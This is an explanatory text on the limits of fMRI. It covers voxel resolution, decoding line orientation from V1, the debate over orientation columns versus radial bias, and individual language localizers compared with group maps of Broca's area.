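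Most voxels in the face area responded strongly to faces, but they differed in how they responded to other things, such as animals, vehicles and acts of communication. When the team grouped voxels with similar responses, they found three types, each in its own part of the face area. The voxels were of ordinary size, so standard scanners could already have detected this structure.

The third type is less certain than the other two because its appearance depends on how strictly the face area is defined. The team tried several statistical thresholds and tabulated three. The strictest admitted 220 voxels across the five people and the middle one admitted 266, and in both cases the voxels fell into two types. The third type appeared only with the loosest threshold, which admitted 328 voxels, including 78 of that type. It may therefore be a feature of the face area's border, where each voxel is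 more likely to include other tissue.

Faces seldom appear alone in films. Scenes of conversation also contain bodies and gestures, so a voxel that responds to faces will seem to respond to talking. The team built a separate model that recorded only how prominent faces were at each moment, and compared how well the two models predicted new data. This addresses most of the problem, but a voxel that responds to an unlabelled feature of a scene could still seem to respond to a labelled one.

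### Below half a millimetre

Scanners have improved a good deal since these studies. In 2023, David Feinberg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described a 7-tesla machine that routinely makes functional images of the human brain with voxels 0.35 to 0.45 mm wide. The cortex is only a few millimetres thick, so voxels this small can separate activity in its upper, middle and lower layers. Even at this resolution, which is among the finest so far for functional imaging of people, each voxel holds thousands of cells.

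A voxel 0.4 mm wide has about 1/240 of the volume of one 2.5 mm wide and a correspondingly weaker signal, so researchers need more repetitions or have to average over many voxels, which gives up some of the resolution they gained. They also often scan only part of the brain. Even with 1.25 mm voxels, McGugin and colleagues covered only a slab 30 mm thick and needed 4 seconds for each image. Small head movements matter more, and blood still drains past neighbouring tissue.

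At this resolution, researchers could test whether car responses in an expert's face area come from different small clusters or a different layer of cortex than face responses, provided they measure those voxels with independent data. If the responses separate, different cells produce them. If they still coincide in voxels of 4,000 cells, the same cells may respond to both faces and cars, or two kinds of cell may be mixed too finely for the scanner to separate.

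## Decoding line orientation from voxels wider than the columns that code it

Averaging hides differences between the cells within a voxel, but a scan records hundreds of voxels, each containing a slightly different mixture of cells. In 2005, the neuroscientists Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong combined the signals from many voxels to work out the tilt of the lines a person was looking at. The brain codes tilt in columns of tissue much narrower than a voxel, so fMRI seemed to have recovered information finer than its resolution. Researchers agree that the decoding works but still disagree about where the information comes from.

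### Orientation columns

The primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain, is the first area of cortex to process most of what the eyes see. Many of its neurons respond best to lines of one orientation, and neurons with the same preference sit together in columns that run through the thickness of the cortex. *Framing orientation selectivity* (de Lange and Ekman, 2018) describes a column in which all the neurons respond to horizontal lines but not to diagonal or vertical ones. Neurons in the columns beside it respond best to other orientations.

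Orientation columns are 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide in monkeys. In humans they are 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide, according to *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022), and a full set of orientations repeats about every 2 mm. A voxel 3 mm wide therefore holds more than one full set. If every orientation has an equal share of the voxel, the voxel's signal will be the same whichever way the lines tilt.

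### From faint preferences to a readable pattern

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people gratings (striped patterns) inside a ring. The stripes had one of eight orientations, 22.5° apart. Each grating flashed on and off for 16 seconds, and the stripes shifted at random between flashes so that no spot in the picture was reliably light or dark. Each person saw each orientation 20 to 24 times.

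The decoder used 400 voxels, each 3 mm wide, from V1 and the neighbouring area V2. For each orientation, a detector multiplied every voxel's signal by a weight and added up the results. A learning algorithm set the weights so that each detector gave its highest total for its own orientation. The decoder classified each new trial as the orientation whose detector had the highest total. Kamitani and Tong always tested it on scanning runs they had left out of training.

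The root-mean-square error was 17.9° for the best of the four people and 31.2° for the worst, compared with 52.8° for guessing. Most mistakes fell on a neighbouring orientation. Eye movements could not explain the result. When the left and right halves of the screen showed different gratings, activity in each hemisphere predicted the orientation of the grating on the opposite side 96% of the time, but on the same side only 55% of the time (chance was 50%).

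Kamitani and Tong proposed that the decoder picked up accidents in the layout of the columns:

1. Columns are irregular, so a voxel may hold slightly more tissue for one orientation than for the others. Unevenly spaced blood vessels could have the same effect.
2. The voxel then responds slightly more to that orientation, although noise mostly swamps the difference.
3. Other voxels have other slight preferences, so each orientation produces its own faint pattern across the whole set.
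4. The decoder learns these patterns and adds up the evidence from all the voxels.

Suppose each voxel's average response to two orientations differs by only 0.2 standard deviations of its noise. If the noise is independent across voxels, the separation between the two patterns grows with the square root of the number of voxels.

| Voxels combined | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy in telling two orientations apart |
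|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 25 | 1 | 69% |
| 100 | 2 | 84% |
| 400 | 4 | 98% |

Neighbouring voxels share some of their noise, so the real gain is smaller. Kamitani and Tong also simulated 100,000 columns in a row, sampled by 100 voxels that shifted slightly from trial to trial, as they would with small head movements. Decoding failed when the sequence of columns was perfectly regular but succeeded when it had some random variation.

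They deliberately used a decoder that only weights and adds voxel responses. A more flexible decoder could work out line orientation by itself, even from the pixel brightnesses of the original image, so its success would not be evidence that the voxels had orientation preferences. Researchers use simple linear probes on artificial neural networks for a similar reason.

### A map across the whole of V1

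The simulation showed that irregular columns could produce the result, but larger structures could produce it too. V1 contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the field. Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, scanned three people as a grating turned slowly through 16 orientations. Voxels tended to respond most strongly to lines that pointed towards the centre of gaze. For example, those covering the area directly above the centre tended to respond most to vertical lines, and those covering the area to its right to horizontal ones. This radial preference changes gradually across V1, so fMRI can detect it even with large voxels.

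Freeman's team then tested whether the decoder relied on this map. They grouped the voxels by the direction from the centre of gaze to the part of the visual field each one responded to, then averaged the voxels in each group. Averaging should largely cancel out accidental differences between single voxels, yet decoding stayed well above chance. When they averaged voxels in random groups instead, decoding fell to chance.

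They also did the reverse, subtracting from each voxel the part of its response that the map predicted. Accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, where chance is about 6%. Subtracting a similar component chosen at random lowered accuracy only to 43%. The remaining 20% was no more than they expected from errors in measuring the map, so they saw no need to assume that columns contributed.

Kamitani and Tong ran a similar check in 2005 and got a different result. They evened out the average response of voxels that represented the same direction from the centre of gaze, and the typical error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°. Different stimuli may explain part of the disagreement. Kamitani and Tong's ring began 1.5° from the centre of gaze, compared with 4.5° for Freeman's. When Freeman's team used gratings that extended closer to the centre, they found no clear radial map there, so the 2005 decoder may have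 had other information in that region.

The two teams also interpreted the decoder's stability differently. In two people, Kamitani and Tong trained the decoder on one day and tested it 31 or 40 days later, and it performed almost as well as when tested on the same day. Kamitani and Tong took this as a sign that the orientation preferences were real properties of the cortex. Freeman and colleagues thought it made columns an unlikely source, because a voxel never covers exactly the same tissue in two sessions. A shift of half a millimetre would change how much of each column a voxel contains but barely change the voxel's position on a large-scale map.

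### Why smoothing could not settle the question

If the information lies in differences between neighbouring voxels, smoothing the images should destroy it. In 2010, Hans Op de Beeck found that smoothing impaired decoding only a little, and argued that decoding therefore depends on coarse patterns. The same year, Jascha Swisher, Tong and others reported that smoothing did make decoding worse. Decoding also still worked after they filtered out the coarse patterns, and they concluded that columns contributed to it.

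Freeman's team repeated both procedures for orientation and also applied them to the position of a checkered wedge that rotated around the centre of gaze. V1 codes position in its large map of the visual field, not in columns. Smoothing and filtering affected the decoding of position and orientation in almost the same way. A large map also contains fine detail, because it reverses direction at the border of V1 and follows the folds of the cortex. The amount of smoothing that decoding can withstand is therefore poor evidence about the size of the structures it depends on.

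### The edge of the picture

The radial map might have had little to do with the orientation preferences of neurons. Where a grating stops at the edge of its ring, the picture contains a mixture of orientations, and the neurons have more contrast to respond to when the stripes point towards the centre than when they run along the edge. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, fed Freeman's gratings into a computer model of V1 and added up its responses across all orientations. This should have left each simulated voxel with no preference, but the voxels still preferred radial lines.

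The model also predicted that different edges would produce different preferences. Roth's team overlaid the same gratings with either a set of rings or a set of wedges, like slices of a pie, and scanned 13 people. Voxels preferred lines pointing towards the centre when the gratings had rings, but the same voxels preferred lines at right angles to those when the gratings had wedges. A decoder trained on one kind of picture scored below chance on the other, but when the researchers shifted all its answers by 90°, it did nearly as well as on the kind it was trained on.

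This is strong evidence that most of the information the decoder used came from an interaction between the stripes and the shape of their frame. Decoding the direction of motion raises a similar problem. *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues* notes that decoders often identify the direction of motion more accurately from V1 than from MT+, an area much more specialized for motion, presumably because of similar biases. An area that gives higher decoding accuracy can thus be less selective for the feature being decoded.

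Edge effects do not fully explain the orientation preferences measured in voxels. Roth, Kay and Merriam used scans of eight people who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs of natural scenes, and fitted two models to each voxel. The first weighted all orientations equally, so it could account for the effects of edges but not for a true orientation preference. The second could weight orientations differently. On average, the second model predicted new data no better than the first, but it did better in the voxels with the clearest signals. The preferences it found in those voxels again formed a smooth, roughly radial map.

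### What the two sides still dispute

Researchers in this debate agree that human V1 has orientation columns and that large-scale biases help the decoder. They disagree about whether the columns add any detectable signal at ordinary fMRI resolutions.

*Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding* (Pratte, Sy, Tong and colleagues, 2016) first reproduced Freeman's result and then argued that its benchmark was too high. Freeman's team had estimated how much accuracy should survive an imperfect removal of the position map by removing the map from a second set of position data. The wedge used to collect those data had sharp edges, which produced brief, peaked responses. Because the method subtracted only a smooth wave, it left extra information about position in the data, which raised the benchmark. When Pratte's team blurred the wedge, or slowed the rotation so that the sluggish blood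 response blurred less detail, orientation decoding beat the benchmark.

That shows radial bias is not the only source, but it does not establish that columns are the other. In a further experiment, Pratte and colleagues found that many voxels had response peaks at several orientations, which known large-scale biases did not predict. Uneven sampling of columns would explain this, but so might a combination of other influences.

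Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017) offer more direct evidence in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*. Within a small patch of V1, they found intermingled 2 mm voxels with reliably opposite preferences, and could decode orientation from either set. A smooth map should give neighbouring voxels similar preferences. Roth, Heeger and Merriam replied that the study's gratings had straight edges as well as curved ones, which should produce a mixture of preferences. Their reply accounts for the mixture, but less obviously for why opposite preferences occur so close together.

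The best evidence against columns as the source of the decoded signal comes from smaller voxels, which should mix fewer columns and so strengthen any signal from them, while leaving edge effects unchanged. Roth and colleagues reduced voxel size from 2 mm to 0.9 mm and found no sign of a signal from columns. In earlier work, two of them had shifted the voxels by 1 mm, half a voxel's width, between training and testing, and accuracy did not fall. They acknowledged that they could not rule out a small contribution from columns. With voxels of 2 to 3 mm, columns probably contribute little if anything to decoding, and accurate decoding alone is not evidence that they contribute.

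Some conclusions hold whatever the source of the orientation signal turns out to be. Kamitani and Tong also showed people two overlapping gratings and told them which one to attend to. A decoder trained on single gratings identified the attended one almost 80% of the time, although the picture was the same whichever grating people attended to. Attention must therefore have changed the activity in early visual areas. Roth's team agreed that this finding still holds.

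### Information in cells that patterns miss

Doris Tsao, who had recorded from face cells in macaques, later used these animals to test the opposite case, whether fMRI can find information that neurons are known to carry. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared fMRI pattern decoding ("MVPA") with recordings from single neurons in the same face patches. In every patch, both methods revealed which way a face was turned. Neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain also carried a great deal of information about whose face it was, but MVPA could not detect it. In one of the patches, called AL, the neurons coded both properties, but MVPA detected only which way the face was turned.

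Dubois and colleagues attributed the difference to the arrangement of the cells. Neurons that prefer the same identity are only weakly clustered, so a voxel containing many of them has only a slight overall preference. Suppose a voxel holds a million cells, each preferring face A or face B at random. The typical imbalance between the two kinds is one divided by the square root of a million, or 0.1% of the cells. If the cells instead come in 100 clumps of 10,000, and the cells in each clump share a preference, the typical imbalance is one divided by the square root of 100, or 10%. The cells carry the same information in both cases, but the voxel's preference is a hundred times stronger in the second.

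Failure to decode information is evidence that it is absent only if decoding would probably have succeeded had it been present. In the monkeys, decoding was unlikely to succeed even if AL carried information about identity, so the scans alone gave no grounds for saying that AL ignores identity. The limit varies between pairs of faces. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that fMRI patterns in people did distinguish two famous faces. With only two faces, however, a decoder may use any difference between them, such as the hair, and succeed without access to a general code for identity.

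Successful decoding shows that the measured pattern differs reliably between the conditions, but not that the brain uses the difference. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, distinguish between the experimenter and the cortex as receivers of a signal. An experimenter can compare 400 voxels from across V1 and V2 at once. Other brain areas receive impulses from particular neurons and may have no access to the slight imbalances between voxels that the decoder depends on.

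### Decoding as a repair for reverse inference

A decoder infers what a person saw or did from their brain activity, so its output is a reverse inference. It has two advantages over reasoning from a single active region. It uses the whole pattern of activity, so a region involved in many tasks can still contribute, and its error rate on new data is known.

In 2009, Poldrack, Yaroslav Halchenko and Stephen Hanson trained a classifier on brain scans of people performing eight different tasks, then used it to identify the task in scans of people who weren't in the training data. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. If the tasks were equally common and the errors evenly spread, the classifier would pick a given task for 80% of the scans where people were doing it and about 3% of the others. That is a Bayes factor of 28, compared with 2.3 for language in Poldrack's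 cube of Broca's area.

The factor of 28 applies only to a choice among those eight tasks. The classifier would still assign one of the eight labels to someone doing a ninth task. Like BrainMap's codes, the labels describe tasks, not the mental processes behind them. A classifier trained on other people can use only patterns that fall in roughly the same place in everyone. The orientation preferences that Kamitani and Tong mapped were scattered differently in each person, and each of their decoders worked from one person's scans.

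Del Pinal and Nathan, who had defended using brain imaging to choose between psychological theories, argued in 2017 that decoding offers a new solution to the problem of reverse inference. Researchers establish the link between pattern and process within the same experiment, instead of taking it from other laboratories' studies of other tasks. They also don't have to assume that each process has its own region.

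### Weiskopf's objection

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, replied that this treats two kinds of reverse inference as one. In a predictive inference, researchers conclude only that certain activity is a reliable sign of a process. In a functional inference, they also conclude that the activity is a sign because it carries out the process. Doctors make predictive inferences when they diagnose diabetes from a blood marker. Likewise, a pattern that reliably accompanied lying could be useful in court even if it didn't produce the intention to deceive. Weiskopf thinks decoding works very well for prediction, but that researchers often present the results as if they had identified a function.

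One reason for his doubt is that classifiers use any detectable difference in the data. In the study of eight tasks, a classifier could use activity from any one of dozens of separate regions to identify the task 30 to 50% of the time, well above chance. These regions can hardly all have carried out the processes that distinguish the tasks. Tasks also differ in what people see and which buttons they press, so activity in the motor cortex may help to identify a task that has nothing essential to do with movement. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* mentions a study that decoded the processing of reinforcement, such as rewards, from 30% of all the voxels in the brain.

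The weights are no better a guide to function. Suppose that voxel A contains a signal plus some noise from the scanner, while voxel B contains no signal and half as much of the same noise. Subtracting twice B from A removes the noise and leaves the signal. The best classifier therefore gives B double the weight of A, so a map coloured by the size of the weights would highlight B more strongly, although only A contains the signal.

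The weights may also change when researchers retrain the classifier. In one comparison that Weiskopf cites, the settings that gave the highest accuracy, about 72%, produced weight maps with a correlation of 0 between rounds of training. Settings that raised the correlation to 0.5 reduced accuracy to 50%. A researcher who wants to know which regions matter may have to accept a less accurate classifier.

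Even a classifier that works on a second task can leave a region's function unclear. In 2009, André Knops and colleagues trained one on activity in part of the parietal lobe to distinguish leftward from rightward eye movements, which it did about 70% of the time. They then applied it to people doing arithmetic, counting "right" as correct for addition and "left" as correct for subtraction. It scored 61% on addition and 49% on subtraction, which means it labeled 61% of the additions and 51% of the subtractions "right", a difference of only ten points. Knops's team concluded that the region takes part in the computations behind both tasks. Weiskopf objects that the region might handle eye movements, some component of arithmetic or a more abstract operation common to both, the same ambiguity that a single active region presents.

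He does think decoding can help researchers choose regions for further study, provided the result is consistent across different classifiers and settings. They can then check whether the decoded information is related to behaviour. In a 2018 study he describes, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues used activity from regions all along the visual pathway for object recognition to decode whether a picture showed something animate, but only some of those regions had activity related to how quickly people categorized the pictures.

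## Group averages and individual maps of language in the left frontal lobe

Kamitani and Tong trained a separate decoder on each person's scans, but most fMRI studies average many people's scans into one map. Averaging reduces noise and lets researchers draw conclusions about people in general, but it requires matching each point in one brain to a point in another. In the left frontal lobe, poor matching has helped prolong a dispute over whether Broca's area is specialized for language or helps with any difficult task.

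### Warping brains to a template

A group analysis usually has four steps:

1. A program shifts, stretches and bends a picture of each person's brain until it matches a standard one, often the template of the Montreal Neurological Institute.
2. It applies the same changes to the person's functional images, so that every voxel gets coordinates in the template.
3. It smooths the images, which blurs some of the remaining differences between people.
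4. At each set of coordinates, it tests whether the average contrast is larger than the variation between people would produce by chance.

The program matches brains by their visible anatomy, but the borders between cortical areas do not reliably follow it. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) collects examples. The primary visual cortex lies along the same groove in everyone, but when researchers located it under the microscope in ten postmortem brains and transferred the results to a template, its position varied. Software that aligns the folds of the cortex works better than plain coordinates for the early visual areas, but not much better for temporal-lobe regions that respond most strongly to one category of picture, such as faces.

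Saxe and her colleagues compared such regions to the Gulf Stream. The point where it leaves the American coast can shift north or south by as much as a hundred kilometres, so oceanographers find it by the temperature of the water, not by latitude and longitude.

### A shared area that nobody has

Suppose a strip of cortex is eight voxels long in the template. In each of ten people, a language area fills the left part of the strip, and an area that responds to difficult tasks of every kind fills the rest. Each voxel's response is 1 for its own kind of task and 0 for the other, and the scanner adds no noise. People differ only in the border between the two areas, which falls after voxel 2 in two people, after voxel 3 in two others, and so on up to voxel 6.

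| Voxel | Average response to language | Average response to difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.0 |

No voxel in any of the ten people responds to both tasks. In the group map, however, voxels 4 and 5 pass an ordinary significance test (p < 0.05) for both, so a researcher would report an area that serves both language and difficult tasks. A region of interest made of these two voxels would have an average response of 0.5 to each task.

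Longer scans would not help, because they reduce noise and this example has none. Scanning more people would make the error worse. With 40 people and the same spread of borders, voxels 3 and 6 would also pass both tests, and the imaginary shared area would double.

EvLab's *What advantages does this method have for me*, a guide from neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, describes a real case in which standard template regions for Broca's area respond weakly to language and also respond to a task that involves remembering locations. When researchers instead select the voxels that respond to language in each person, the language effect is several times larger and the response to the spatial task disappears.

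Nieto-Castañón and Fedorenko (2012), in *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*, worked out how much such variation weakens group analyses. Group analyses gained very little from a cleaner signal, as the invented example would predict. Analyses that located regions person by person usually detected more and separated neighbouring functions better, even when both methods used the same total amount of data. The equal totals matter because a localizer takes scanning time that could go to the main experiment. Where an area falls in nearly the same place in everyone, the localizer may not be the best use of that time.

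The choice of method can also change a study's conclusion. *Localization of load sensitivity of working memory storage* (Feredoes and Postle, 2007) tested rival theories about whether the prefrontal cortex stores the contents of working memory. Its single-subject and group-averaged results differed in kind as well as in size.

### Sentences against lists of nonwords

In 2010, Fedorenko, Kanwisher and three colleagues described a functional localizer for language. People in the scanner read sentences and lists of nonwords, which the team made by recombining the syllables of real words. The lists resemble the sentences in length and spelling but lack most of their meaning and all of their structure. About 15 to 20 minutes of scanning is enough to find the regions that respond more to the sentences than to the lists.

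All 25 people in the main sample had such activity in the left temporal and frontal lobes. But no voxel in the template was active in more than 18 of them, and only two voxels were active in that many. Within a region, the pattern of the contrast was fairly stable across runs in the same person, with an average correlation of 0.52, compared with only 0.10 between different people. Noise would have lowered both figures, so most of the gap reflects real differences in where people's language areas lie.

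Language activates many patches of cortex, which makes it hard to decide which patch in one brain corresponds to which in another. The team used the group to set boundaries and the individual to fill them:

1. They laid the 25 individual maps on top of one another and counted how many people had activity at each voxel.
2. A program divided this count map into 180 parcels, each built around a local peak.
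3. They kept the 16 parcels in which at least 20 of the 25 people had some activity.
4. Within each parcel, they defined a person's region as the voxels that were active in that person.

A parcel has to be large to allow for differences between people. In the left inferior frontal gyrus, a person's own region filled only about 15% of the parcel on average.

To avoid double dipping, the team left each person's first run out of all these steps and used it to measure the regions' responses. They also required each region to respond more to sentences than to a fixed point on the screen, and to show the same contrast in new people and with spoken material.

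Thirteen of the 16 regions met these conditions or narrowly missed one. Two of the rejected regions were in the medial prefrontal cortex, where sentences did not reliably raise the signal above its resting level. They may have appeared in the contrast only because nonwords lowered the signal more. In all 13 accepted regions, the difference in signal between sentences and nonwords was larger in each person's own voxels than in the voxels from an ordinary group map.

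Many laboratories now use a variant of this method. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* (2026), a study of children, used five left-hemisphere parcels derived from 220 adults and selected the 10% of voxels in each parcel that responded most strongly in each child. A fixed statistical threshold would have given smaller regions to people with noisier scans. Localizers have also become quicker. A version in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (2026) takes about a fifth of the original time, and *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025) combines tests for many regions in one procedure.

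### Two kinds of tissue in Broca's area

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, applied the localizer to the old dispute. They scanned 40 people and defined Broca's area as Brodmann areas 44 and 45, which anatomists distinguish by how their cells are arranged. After each sentence or list of nonwords, people decided whether a particular item had appeared in it. This was considerably harder with nonwords, so voxels that responded more to sentences were candidates for a language area, and those that responded more to nonwords were candidates for an area that responds to mental effort of any kind.

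The team then measured both sets of voxels during six other tasks, each with a hard and an easy version. Between 13 and 16 people did each task. In three of the tasks, they added large or small numbers, remembered more or fewer locations, or remembered more or fewer digits. In the other three, they held back an automatic response, as in the Stroop task, where a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

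The table gives differences in percent BOLD signal. The localizer row shows sentences minus nonwords for the language areas and nonwords minus sentences for the effort areas. All other rows show hard minus easy, and an asterisk marks a significant increase.

| Task | Language area in 45 | Language area in 44 | Effort area in 45 | Effort area in 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer | 0.35* | 0.32* | 0.38* | 0.35* |
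| Arithmetic | −0.02 | −0.004 | 0.49* | 0.22* |
| Memory for locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46* | 0.27* |
| Memory for digits | −0.04 | 0.28* | 0.11 | 0.32* |
| Interference, version 1 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.24* | 0.31* |
| Interference, version 2 | −0.20 | −0.005 | 0.49* | 0.40* |
| Stroop | 0.08 | 0.28* | 0.40* | 0.33* |

The effort regions responded more to the harder version in 11 of the 12 comparisons outside the localizer, while the language region in Brodmann area 45 did so in none. A difference of zero could also mean that both versions activate a region equally, but the team also compared each condition with rest and found little response in the language region to anything except language.

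The evidence for language selectivity is weaker for the part of the language area in Brodmann area 44. Its responses to digits and to the Stroop task were almost as large as its response to the localizer. People may say digits and colour names to themselves, so these may be language responses. Signal may also have leaked in from neighbouring tissue that responds to mental effort, since the team smoothed its images with a 4 mm filter. Or this part may not be selective for language. Fedorenko and colleagues noted that the part in Brodmann area 45 was "particularly selective".

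Some of the separation between the two areas comes from the method. The team selected them with opposite contrasts, so no voxel could belong to both, and a voxel that responded equally to sentences and nonwords belonged to neither. But this selection did not determine the responses to the other six tasks. If Broca's area were uniform and its voxels had been split into two sets only by noise, both sets would have responded alike to harder sums. In area 45, the difference in response between harder and easier sums was −0.02 in one set and 0.49 in the other.

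Both kinds of tissue were present in at least 90% of people and had a similar layout, with effort tissue in front of, behind, above and below the language area. Averaging over Broca's area will therefore mix signals from the two, and a stroke that damages the area will affect both. The mixture may also help explain why activity in Poldrack's cube was weak evidence of language, with a Bayes factor of 2.3. Most of the coordinates he counted came from group maps, and both language tasks and other difficult tasks would have produced coordinates inside the cube.

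The study's outline of Broca's area was itself a group average. The folds of the left frontal lobe vary greatly from person to person, and the borders of areas 44 and 45 do not follow them closely, so the team used the usual estimates in template coordinates. Some voxels assigned to area 45 may have been in area 44 in a given participant, or outside Broca's area. This makes the comparison between the two areas less certain but does not affect the finding that two very different kinds of tissue lie next to each other.

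Later studies agree with the main result. *Domain-general and language-specific contributions to speech production in a second language* (2024) located effort regions using hard and easy visual memory tests. None of these regions responded significantly more to clear speech than to degraded speech. *The Extended Language Network* (2026), a study of 772 people, compared the individual method with fixed sets of voxels in the template. It attributes the weaker selectivity of the fixed sets to their inclusion of tissue that does not respond to language, which lowers the measured response to sentences, and tissue from nearby effort areas, which raises the response to memory tasks.

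### The dispute over localizers

Localizers had critics well before these studies. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues argued in *A critique of functional localisers* (Friston, Rotshtein et al., 2006) that separate localizer scans can be unnecessary and can give a biased picture of how functions are arranged in the brain. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher defended the method in the same issue of *NeuroImage*, and Friston and Henson (2006) replied in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*.

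The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Friston and Henson accepted that brains differ and that researchers can analyse each one separately. They objected to running the localizer as a separate experiment and to averaging over all the voxels it picks out. They also resented the pressure to conform. A reviewer had recently recommended rejecting one of Friston's papers, partly because it did not use regions of interest in the way "now standard in the field".

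#### Circularity

Friston and Henson wrote that a localizer can address only "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels". If researchers select voxels because they respond to sentences, finding that they do so tells the researchers nothing new. This objection is correct, but it applies only to the contrast used for selection. Selecting voxels by their response to sentences did not determine their response to arithmetic, which was the result relevant to the dispute about Broca's area.

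Their objection is stronger for the rest of the brain. Data from a single region cannot show that a function is absent elsewhere. The usual contrast of faces with objects also shows activity in occipital and superior temporal cortex, yet many people outside the field think the fusiform face area alone processes faces. Saxe and colleagues recommended combining several localized regions with a search of the whole brain. Friston and Henson answered that a whole-brain analysis is already equivalent to every possible localizer analysis, which makes the localizer redundant. This is true for a map of one person's brain, but not for a group map in template coordinates, where averaging may already have mixed neighbouring areas.

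#### Statistical power

Saxe and colleagues claimed that testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels brings a "massive increase" in statistical power, because it requires a much milder correction for multiple tests. They noted that of 1,705 published imaging articles that reported a p-value for a brain location, 49% gave only uncorrected values. Friston and Henson called the claim "nonsense", because the correction depends on how much of the brain is searched, and anyone can restrict a voxel-by-voxel search to a small volume.

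Saxe and colleagues were right that restricting the search reduces the correction needed for multiple tests, but it does not realign the participants' brains. In the invented example, a search limited to voxels 4 and 5 would need almost no correction and would still appear to find an area that serves both tasks. The individual method has an advantage there because it measures the right tissue in each person, and Saxe and colleagues would have had a better argument if they had put less emphasis on the number of tests.

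#### Hidden interactions

Researchers who use a localizer also assume that a region's preference stays the same in other circumstances. Suppose a region responds more to sentences than to nonwords by 0.4% when people have to remember them, but equally to both when people only read them. A localizer with a memory test would find this region. If the main experiment then used reading alone, the region would show no preference for sentences, and the researcher could not tell whether the new sentences or the new task was responsible.

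Friston's group preferred a factorial design, which here would test both sentences and nonwords with and without a memory test. Comparing sentences with nonwords can then locate the region, and the same data can be used to test whether its preference for sentences depends on the task. Some evidence suggests that the task matters little. The 2010 localizer produced similar maps when people only read and when they also had a memory test, and the contrast recurred with spoken material. But different people did the two reading versions, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of the task on this preference.

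Saxe and colleagues replied that extra conditions leave less time for the ones that matter. This is often untrue, because in a balanced factorial design every trial contributes to each of the main comparisons. Friston and Henson could add that pooling all the data gives a better estimate of the noise. Their proposal works well if the conditions can be combined, as when the objects in a picture can have the same or a different shape and the same or a different depth. It is much less practical for the question about Broca's area, because hard and easy sums do not come in sentence and nonword versions.

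Measuring the localizing effect again in new data can also be useful. In 1998, Russell Epstein and Kanwisher found a region that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. In a second experiment, they showed furnished rooms, empty rooms and the furniture alone. Empty rooms activated the region as strongly as furnished ones, which suggested that it responds to the layout of a space. That comparison depended on the size of the response to furnished rooms, so they had to measure it in data they had not used to select the voxels.

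#### Averages and different places

An average over a region represents it accurately only if its parts respond alike. Averaging over Broca's area would have hidden two opposite response patterns, which supports Friston's group on this point. Averaging over the language area inside it may hide further divisions. Saxe and colleagues answered that researchers can check for such divisions, and that a single voxel is also an average. Both replies are true, but the second shows only that voxel-level analyses have the same problem.

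Friston and Henson also raised the possibility that different people perform the same function in different places. If some people use one region and others use an anatomically separate one, researchers using a localizer will give both regions the same name, and their results won't show the difference. The parcels introduced in 2010 limit how far apart such regions can be, but each person's region fills only a small part of a parcel, so two separate regions can still fall within the same one. Reporting the location of each person's region would reveal most of these cases.

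#### How stable a localized region is

A localizer is useful only if it selects the same voxels each time. Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, scanned 45 volunteers twice to locate regions that respond to words and to objects. The selected voxels shifted between scans of the same person, and overlapped most when the threshold for including them was low. Noise can easily move the peaks that remain under a strict threshold, but lowering the threshold includes more neighbouring tissue.

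Surgeons have particular reason to worry about such shifts. In *Subject-specific Functional ROIs Enhance Reliability in Language FMRI* (2025), Van Kube, Thomas and colleagues scanned 24 healthy volunteers on two days using a German version of an established language task. They found individually defined regions more reliable than the usual thresholded maps.

Localizers have become more common since 2006, when Friston and Henson suspected that they would disappear as high-resolution imaging and pattern analysis spread. Both methods have spread too, and pattern analysis gave researchers a way to look for the divisions within a localized region that Friston's group had warned about.

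### Long scans and maps borrowed from other people

Another way to map one person's brain is to scan it for much longer. Researchers have scanned single volunteers for hours at rest, with no task, and grouped voxels whose signals rise and fall together into networks. If noise is independent over time, extending a scan from ten minutes to five hours reduces the noise in the average by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. *Bayesian brain mapping* (Derman, Da Silva Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as crucial in showing how much the layout of networks differs from person to person.

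Few patients can spend hours in a scanner, so Derman and colleagues combine a scan of ordinary length with a map of the population. For each network, the population map gives two numbers at every point in the brain: how strongly people's signals there follow the network on average, and how much people differ. These serve as a prior, in the same sense as in Bayes' rule, and the person's own scan updates it. In simplified form, the result at a single point is:

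estimate = population average + w × (person's measurement − population average)

w = variance between people / (variance between people + noise variance in the person's scan)

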